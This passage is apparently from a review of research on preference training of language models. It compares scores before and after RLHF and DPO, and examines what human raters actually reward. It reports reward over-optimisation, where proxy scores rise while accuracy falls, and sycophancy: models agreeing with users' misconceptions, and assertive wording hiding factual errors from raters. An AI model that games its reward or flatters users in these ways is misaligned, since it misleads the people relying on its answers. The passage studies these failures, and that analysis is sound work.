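### Summaries, where raters could check the source

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had used the same method at OpenAI on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their comparison is cleaner than InstructGPT's because the SFT models were both the starting point for PPO and the baseline in the tests.

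Raters preferred the 1.3B preference-trained model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors in 61 per cent of comparisons. The figure for an SFT model ten times larger was 43 per cent. Preference training also made the summaries longer, and length explained about a third of the gap in rater preference between the 6.7B preference-trained and SFT models. After adjustment for length, the 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries were still preferred to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

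In a separate test, raters scored each summary for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models beat the SFT models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The preference-trained 6.7B model received a perfect overall score for 45 per cent of its summaries, compared with 20 per cent for the SFT model. Accuracy meant agreement with the post, and raters could check this by reading the short post, so the result is better evidence of quality than a preference between two answers about the outside world.

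In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the raters had been satisfied with results that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, trained the raters on that definition, and gave them regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). InstructGPT's raters also had detailed instructions and close contact with researchers, but they were told to put helpfulness first when judging outputs for training. That difference may help explain why accuracy improved in the summary project, while made-up content increased between the SFT model and InstructGPT.

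The reward model learned more than surface features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model preferred the original 97 per cent of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for human raters.

Stronger optimisation eventually exposed such errors. The researchers trained a series of models against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people preferred them less as the reward model's scores rose. Two years later, Gao and colleagues studied this effect, known as over-optimisation, using a reward model in place of human raters.

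Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their model with an SFT model trained on better example summaries. Such a model might have closed part of the gap. The preference data took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the team lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting better examples.

### Helpful and harmless training at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did not use SFT on example answers. Before reinforcement learning, their models received only context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a fixed prompt were always present. The researchers consider this close to simple prompting, so comparing their trained models with the base model shows the effect of preference training more clearly than the same comparison does for InstructGPT.

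Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which training then discouraged. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

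The effect on benchmarks depended on model size. After RLHF, small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. The 13B and 52B models did about as well as before when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, they improved on all of the main benchmarks except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This pattern is consistent with the models getting better at working out what a question asks for without learning new facts. Preference training on ordinary conversation also improved programming scores in models that had already been trained on code.

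Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF barely reduces large models' abilities. Their large models improved on HellaSwag, which is hard to reconcile with the drop OpenAI found on that benchmark under plain PPO. The two projects differed in their data, their starting models and the abilities they tested, so the alignment tax probably results from particular training choices.

On TruthfulQA, the large models improved, and the gain grew with model size. The researchers used a multiple-choice version, which did not test whether the models invented things in longer answers. They had not focused on honesty, and they expected methods other than human feedback alone to improve it more effectively.

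In their data, approval also depended heavily on the question raters were answering. A reward model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Training on both kinds of choice produced models that were helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the combination better.

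To look for over-optimisation, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against only one of the models. Both models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test can detect errors peculiar to one half of the data but not errors common to both, a limitation it shares with the use of a second group of contractors in InstructGPT. Crowd workers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, but Bai and colleagues advise caution because this result may not represent performance on real tasks.

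### Exam scores and calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a smaller before-and-after comparison on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0. The questions have an answer key, so the scores measure correctness, and they hardly changed. Like the headline results for InstructGPT, however, they compare the finished model with the base model and do not show how the model changed between SFT and RLHF.

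Training worsened GPT-4's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Among answers to which a well-calibrated model gives an 80 per cent probability, about 80 per cent are correct. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

The theory of preference training suggests one possible cause. Suppose the base model gives its favourite option a probability of 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions. If the reward model scores the favourite higher by β whether or not it is correct, ideal training raises its probability to 80 per cent. The model still picks the same option, so its exam score stays the same, but it becomes overconfident. OpenAI did not establish that this was the cause.

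### Comparisons since 2025

The recent reports on Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra don't compare the models before and after preference training, but independent researchers have run controlled tests on smaller open models.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a small developer's three attempts to use DPO to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. The attempts spanned two generations of the model, and none succeeded. The developer warns that when a model's existing tendency is strong and the dataset is small, DPO can fit the training pairs perfectly without changing the model's behaviour.

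Developers can also let others make the comparison by releasing a model from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI did this with its open model OLMo 3, publishing versions of the Instruct model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures the factual accuracy of the 7B versions by counting how many claims in each answer are supported. The DPO model made more supported claims than the SFT model, but it also refused to answer more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the proportion of claims that were supported.

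The same researchers trained another model from the OLMo 3 base using SFT alone, on answers rewritten to match what the model already knew. A larger share of its claims were supported than for any of the three released versions, and the number of supported claims was about the same. In this test, training on better example answers worked at least as well as adding preference training and verifiable rewards.

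## Training comparisons scored against known answers

Open models let researchers isolate the effect of preference training better than most developers' reports do. Researchers train copies of one SFT model on different preference data and give every copy the same tests. If the tests have an answer key, a copy's score cannot rise merely because its answers sound better.

### One starting model, fourteen datasets

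Ivison and colleagues ran this experiment with Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Some benchmarks have answer keys, but others depend on an AI model's judgment.

| Category | Benchmarks | What does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | MMLU | An answer key for multiple-choice questions |
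| Reasoning | GSM8k (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard | An answer key for the final answer |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Test cases run on the program |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Two trained classifiers, one for truth and one for informativeness |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | A classifier that detects toxic text; GPT-4, which detects refusals |
| Instruction following | IFEval | A program that checks constraints such as a minimum length |
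| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2 | An AI judge's preference between two answers |

AlpacaEval measures how much an AI model, rather than a person, approves of a response. It supplies two of the three tests in the instruction-following category, so a higher score in that category doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows instructions more exactly.

The next table shows the SFT model's scores and the results of training on four of the datasets.

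| Training data | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's ratings) | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
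| Arena votes, 2024 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons, gave the best overall result. It raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, but left factual knowledge unchanged. None of the 14 datasets changed knowledge much, and the trained models all scored between 54.7 and 55.7 on it. Truthfulness rose with 12 of the datasets. Coding improved with seven and got worse with the other seven.

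Preference training can make a model more truthful without teaching it anything new, by making it favour a correction over a misconception when it has seen both. Some of the gain may also come from models evading fewer questions, since TruthfulQA credits only answers that are both true and informative.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because automatic grading also exaggerated InstructGPT's improvement on this benchmark. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain. Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA's questions, and a model they trained only on comparisons about those questions scored 55.7, slightly below the SFT model.

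Training on Arena votes improved reasoning and instruction following but lowered the safety score, by 24 points with the 2023 votes and 34 points with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. But part of the score depends on whether a model refuses malicious requests, so users voting against refusals could also have caused some of the drop. With the 2023 votes, the safety score also depended on the training algorithm. It was 79.4 after PPO and 67.3 after DPO.

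The three datasets that lowered the average across all categories all recorded human choices: the two sets of Arena votes and a set of about 9,700 comparisons from a project called AlpacaFarm. But this doesn't show that human judgment makes worse training data, because training on AlpacaFarm's GPT-4-judged comparisons gave an average only 0.7 points higher, with twice as many comparisons. How researchers question raters may matter more. In a small dataset called HelpSteer, people scored several qualities of each answer separately. Its 9,270 comparisons produced almost the same average as Anthropic's 158,530, where workers just chose the better reply.

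### Better reward models and longer training

Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO, using the same preference data from five of the datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (2.5). The PPO models were much more likely to write out their working on mathematics and reasoning problems, which may explain part of their advantage there.

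The researchers then tried to improve the reward model. One of their measures was best-of-N, in which the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each question. On GSM8k, the SFT model alone scored 46 per cent. This rose to 60.5 per cent with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 67 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one. The SFT model could already solve many problems it usually got wrong, and the larger reward model was better at identifying the correct solutions.

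PPO achieved only part of this improvement, raising the GSM8k score to 53 per cent with the smaller reward model and 58 per cent with the larger one. The larger reward model raised the average across all the benchmarks by only 0.6 points, mostly through gains in mathematics. Training the smaller reward model on more varied preference data raised its score on a test of preference prediction from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with that reward model did slightly worse overall. A reward model can become much better at predicting which answers people or AI judges prefer without producing a better assistant.

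Approval and correctness diverged more clearly when the researchers ran PPO through the training prompts three times instead of once. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose throughout. IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8k scores peaked at the end of it, then both declined. MMLU scores barely changed. Weakening the KL penalty produced a similar split, as AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the weakest setting while GSM8k scores fell.

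The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 also relies on them, so optimising harder for the reward model's score naturally raised the AlpacaEval 2 score. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model as their standard of quality, whereas this experiment used answer keys and a program that checked constraints. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have continued training while the model got worse at arithmetic problems and at following exact instructions.

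The broad pattern held for a newer starting model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. After PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, truthfulness rose from 59.2 to 72.8 and instruction following from 42.6 to 55.8. Knowledge rose from 58.0 to 58.5, and coding fell from 56.4 to 55.0.

### Why another study found less truthful models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about truthfulness. They trained four base models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They first put each model through SFT on the preferred answers, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent.

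This appears to be a relative decrease, so a model that had scored 40 per cent would drop to 30. The researchers use a relative figure for an ethics test, describing a fall in the error rate from 56.8 per cent to about 39 as a 31 per cent improvement.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues measured the change from the base model and attribute most of the lost accuracy to SFT. Ivison and colleagues measured the change in truthfulness from the SFT model, so their comparison excludes the stage where Li and colleagues found the largest loss.

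The preference data alone cannot explain the rest, because both studies used Anthropic's dataset. Tülu 2's truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 65.6 after DPO on all of it. But Li and colleagues also used the preferred answers as examples to imitate, and a preferred answer can still be poor if the alternative was worse. An automatic classifier rated 5.7 per cent of the preferred answers in their data as highly toxic, against 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. A model trained to choose between such answers learns to avoid the worse one, but if it is trained to copy the preferred answer, it learns that answer's faults too.

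The studies also scored TruthfulQA differently. Tülu 2 wrote its own answers, and classifiers judged them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the models had to repeat the correct option from a list of four or five. This can be hard for a small model. In one example from the paper, a model was asked whether more people are alive today than have died, and it gave the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one. The smallest base model failed to repeat any of the options 8 per cent of the time, and the researchers don't report how often this happened after training. Some of the apparent loss of truthfulness may therefore be because the models got worse at following this format.

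Bai and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but their large models improved, and the gains grew with model size. Model size is therefore another plausible reason for the difference. No experiment has varied the size, the SFT data and the scoring method one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The 25 per cent figure is best read as the result of one complete training procedure on small models, with most of it due to SFT.

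Two other results from Li and colleagues show how a test with known answers can mislead. In the bias test, they asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, and the share of "yes" answers rose from below 40 per cent to above 80. In the ethics test, models had to say whether each of 983 wrong actions was wrong, so the correct answer was always "yes". Models answered "no" less often after training. If training only made models more likely to say "yes", they would score as more biased on the first test and more ethical on the second, without any change in moral judgment. The researchers suggest that agreeableness contributed to the bias result, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Including harmless actions in the ethics test would have distinguished between the two explanations.

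### What each stage adds in OLMo 3

*Tülu 3*, a 2024 release of open models, data and training code, used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and OLMo 3 follows the same order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after every stage for the Instruct models, which answer directly, and the Think models, which write out their reasoning first. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter versions, with the updated 3.1 release as the final stage.

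| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final | Think: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (instructions a program can check) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
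| PopQA (short factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the Instruct model's scores on every benchmark in the table, with much larger gains in mathematics and programming than Tülu 2 showed. But OLMo 3's preference data contained no human choices between answers. For most of it, the developers labelled a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected, without having the two compared. They call this delta learning, because the model learns from the difference in ability. The Think models used only such pairs, while the Instruct models also learned from pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The gains show what DPO can do with a strong contrast in ability, but they are little evidence about training on raters' approval.

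They do help show whether preference training adds anything that more SFT would not. When Ettinger and colleagues gave the Think model further SFT on the larger model's answers, its performance got worse. When they instead paired the same kind of answers with much weaker ones and trained with DPO, it improved because of the contrast between the answers and not just the extra training.

The developers also tested several sources of preference data on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. In one comparison, the overall average hid a trade between approval and correctness. Switching from their older preference data to newer data judged by GPT-4.1 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 to 47.5 but lowered the average of the other eight benchmarks from 58.1 to 56.4, so the average of all nine barely changed (55.5 to 55.4). The developers suspected that the newer answers were too uniformly good to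 provide a useful contrast, so they included answers from weaker models, chose the worst answer as the rejected one, and added delta-learning pairs. The average of the same eight benchmarks then reached 61.7, compared with 55.4 for the SFT model.

DPO raised the Think models' approval scores but lowered their scores for following instructions exactly. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 9.5 points at 32 billion parameters and by 6.7 at 7 billion. Scores on IFEval and IFBench, where a program checks whether the model followed the instructions, fell by two or three points at both sizes. These drops are modest, and IFEval scores vary by almost a point between repeated runs, but all four comparisons showed a drop.

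The final stage most improved skills that a program can check. The Instruct model's AIME score more than doubled, and the Think model's IFBench score nearly doubled. Training rewarded the Think model for obeying checkable constraints, but IFBench tests constraints it had not trained on, so the gain reflects more than practice on the test. Both models' AlpacaEval 2 scores fell by about ten points. The finished Think model got the same score from that benchmark's AI judge as its SFT version, although it was better at mathematics, programming and following precise instructions.

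This stage also included general chat prompts, where another language model scored the responses. These made up about a fifth of the Think models' prompts and three tenths of the Instruct models'. In a separate experiment, the developers trained a model only on checkable instructions, and its AlpacaEval score dropped as its IFEval score rose. Mixing in other tasks and rewards prevented the drop. A checkable reward can therefore also lead to over-optimisation if it covers only part of what users want.

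PopQA scores rose after DPO and fell after the final stage in all four OLMo 3 models, which doesn't fit the usual claim that preference training leaves factual recall unchanged. The score varies by only about 0.2 points between repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely cause. The scoring checks whether the response contains the expected answer, so a longer response that names several possibilities could have an advantage. Ettinger and colleagues don't establish whether the models remembered more facts after DPO or simply mentioned more possible answers.

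The scores also have two limits as estimates of what each stage contributes. First, the developers used their benchmark suite to choose datasets, training settings and model versions, so the scores tend to favour the versions they kept. Second, reinforcement learning generally worked better when it began from the DPO model than from the SFT model, so DPO contributed to some of the later gains. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, and its developers released a version after each stage. Testing those versions could show how much the effect of DPO depends on when it happens.

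### Requests without an answer key

Answer keys don't cover career advice, difficult letters or short stories. Ettinger and colleagues note that people mostly use language models for general tasks such as seeking advice and recalling information. Of the benchmarks in the OLMo 3 table, only AlpacaEval 2 covers open-ended requests broadly, and it measures an AI judge's preference.

The OLMo 3 developers had to rely partly on their own impressions when they tuned the Instruct models. In the chat data, they limited how much longer a preferred answer could be than the rejected one. This made the model more concise but lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. The team kept the limit because they almost always preferred the shorter, more direct answers in informal tests. They could measure the drop in mathematics scores at that stage, but they had no benchmark for whether users got better advice.

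A model can also score well on known-answer tests while behaving worse in conversation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final training stage. Training only on delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. These pairs cannot have directly introduced human raters' liking for agreement, though the models that wrote or judged the answers may have passed it on. Most answer-key benchmarks do not tell the model what the user believes, so a model can answer correctly on them and still abandon the answer when a user confidently suggests another.

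## What rating data show that raters reward

Training experiments can show approval rising while accuracy falls, but they don't show what raters liked about the answers they preferred. To find out, researchers measure features of each rated answer, such as errors, tone or agreement with the user, and check which features go with higher scores.

### How much factual errors lower a score

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected overall scores and error labels from separate groups of crowd workers. One group rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other checked for ten types of error, such as refusals of reasonable requests, repetition and false statements, and was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models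 wrote most of them and people wrote the rest.

The groups had to be separate because checking for errors changes how people score. When workers looked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than the first group's did.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score, holding the others constant. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request (such as misreporting the article in a summary) lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, though they were the rarest.

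Raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded much. Unreliable labels could also explain part of the small effect, because random mistakes in labelling make an effect look smaller than it is. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

An attention check in the same study suggests that overall impressions also influence judgments of accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed workers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt.

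This may explain why other data seem to show that raters care a great deal about correctness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which a person's rating of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their rating of its overall quality. That would happen if raters checked the facts and scored accordingly, but also if they assumed that answers they liked were correct.

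### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
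|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

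The researchers sampled about 60 answers from each of five conditions, so the rates for each condition are imprecise. They also knew what the experiment was testing. The evidence that crowd workers missed most errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that assertive answers contained more errors.

Answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that the tone raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assertive anyway.

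Hosking and colleagues compared the assertiveness of Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same quality score, Llama 2's responses sounded more assertive. This is preliminary evidence that RLHF may have raised its assertiveness by more than its quality. But the models also differ in size, training data and developer, so a proper test would start from the same base model.

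Llama 2 also changed its tone more when instructed to. When asked how to make sloe gin, it at first warned that doing so might be illegal and gave no recipe. When told to be authoritative, it called the drink "delicious" and began listing ingredients. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how strongly they follow style instructions.

### What people say they value and what they reward

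*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important several qualities were in an AI's answers, from 0 to 100. Factuality averaged 88.7, just below helpfulness (89.6) and far above creativity (69.8) and reflecting the participant's own values (54.2). In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

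The researchers used software to measure twelve features of each response. Seven were proxies for qualities in the survey; for example, similarity to the prompt was the proxy for helpfulness. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusal language.

Among responses to the same message, length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. The same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher, and in refusal language with a rating 2.1 points lower. The model's identity and the response's position on the screen explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6 per cent, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 per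 cent, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6 per cent.

A weak link between the factuality proxy and the ratings is little evidence of how much people reward factual answers, so it doesn't establish that people say they want facts but reward length. The proxy counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, so an invented date scored as well as a real one. It had almost no association with how factual participants thought a response was (0.01 on a standardised scale), while length had a stronger one (0.09).

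Participants' stated priorities matched their ratings better when Chen and colleagues used other participants' perceptions instead of text proxies. For each model, they averaged how factual, creative or safe other people had found its responses. Participants who gave a quality higher priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average coefficient for this match was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the text proxies. It was -0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

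Models that people perceived as strong on one quality usually seemed strong on the others too, so part of the match could reflect general quality. After the researchers removed that shared component, a smaller match of 0.29 remained. Participants who prioritised factuality seem to have favoured models that other people found factual. But nobody checked whether the responses were true, and both groups could have made the same mistakes.

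### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for sharing the user's opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a small number of human-readable features explained much of the preference signal across seven datasets.

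Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so its errors affect this comparison.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, so that a reply could not both agree with the user and be true. They compared three kinds of reply: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. To make the agreeing replies convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

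The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the plain correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. That figure overstates how much the model favoured agreement, because only the agreeing reply gave reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions.

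Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They judged someone else's mistaken belief, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer answers that agree with their own mistakes.

The researchers also had the reward model choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. This reduced sycophancy overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75 per cent of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal selector that chose a truthful reply whenever one was available.

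Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But an earlier Claude model repeated such mistakes less often under best-of-N selection with the same reward model. This fits the theory that the effect of training depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the reward.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement by having an AI judge assess both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Arena votes and only 1.5 points for Community Alignment,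 a dataset from raters in five countries.

Raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually appropriate, by over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and the Arena votes. But Arena voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 23.4 points. Raters in Anthropic's data favoured it by 3.4 points, and those in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Raters therefore differ in how much they favour flattery, though a model trained on many valid claims could still learn to agree with claims in general.

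### Unstable ratings and disagreement

A rating is weak evidence of any preference if the same person would give a different one on another day. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical exchanges that the same PRISM participant had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same greeting and reply at 10, 50 and 100.

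The researchers selected 44 cases in which identical exchanges had received different scores, and judged that 57 per cent reflected no real preference. Because of how the cases were selected, this percentage does not apply to ratings in general. Many involved greetings or other generic content, where a rater has little reason to choose one score over another.

Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their choices were much less consistent when they had originally called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

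In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained their decisions, but in 200 trials the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. They didn't report the swap in 91 per cent of these trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This shows that people can justify a choice they didn't make, so written reasons are poor evidence of what drove a rating. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

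Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets with several ratings per pair of answers. After they set aside pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the amount of detail in the answers played a part in 38 and 44 per cent, and errors in only 14 and 24 per cent. Others came from formatting, personal taste or unclear requests. When raters disagreed, standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much as when raters agreed, so training can turn a divided opinion into a clear preference.

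### How a biased rating can still be informative

Random inconsistency weakens the signal from ratings without reversing it, as Aouad and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels suggested. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the preference labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed for an 86-million-parameter model, and when 33 per cent were reversed for a 2-billion-parameter model. Even with 30 per cent reversed, the smaller model predicted more than 61 per cent of choices correctly. Best-of-N selection failed to bring any improvement only at 50 per cent, when the labels carried no information.

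Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistency among real raters is not random. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since someone who rates almost everything as very harmful will also look consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

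Systematically biased ratings can also contain useful information. Suppose half of a model's answers are assertive and half cautious, with factual errors in 24.6 per cent of the assertive answers and 12.5 per cent of the cautious ones, the rates Hosking and colleagues found. About 46 per cent of the error-free answers are then assertive, compared with 66 per cent of those with errors. If being error-free adds *a* points to an answer's reward and being assertive adds *b*, the error-free answers score higher on average as long as *b* is less than five times *a*. By the covariance result, light training would then make the model more accurate even though raters like assertiveness.

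However, *a* depends on raters noticing errors, and Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they were told to check the facts. Raters who aren't looking for errors may notice even fewer, which could make *a* small enough for the bias to outweigh it.

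## Response length and formatting as hidden causes of the gains

An answer's length can be measured more objectively than its assertiveness. Length had the strongest link with ratings in the PRISM data, and preference training tends to make answers longer. In OpenAI's summary project, length explained about a third of the preference-trained model's advantage over the SFT model. A later experiment on other tasks found a much larger effect.

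### Comparing answers of similar length

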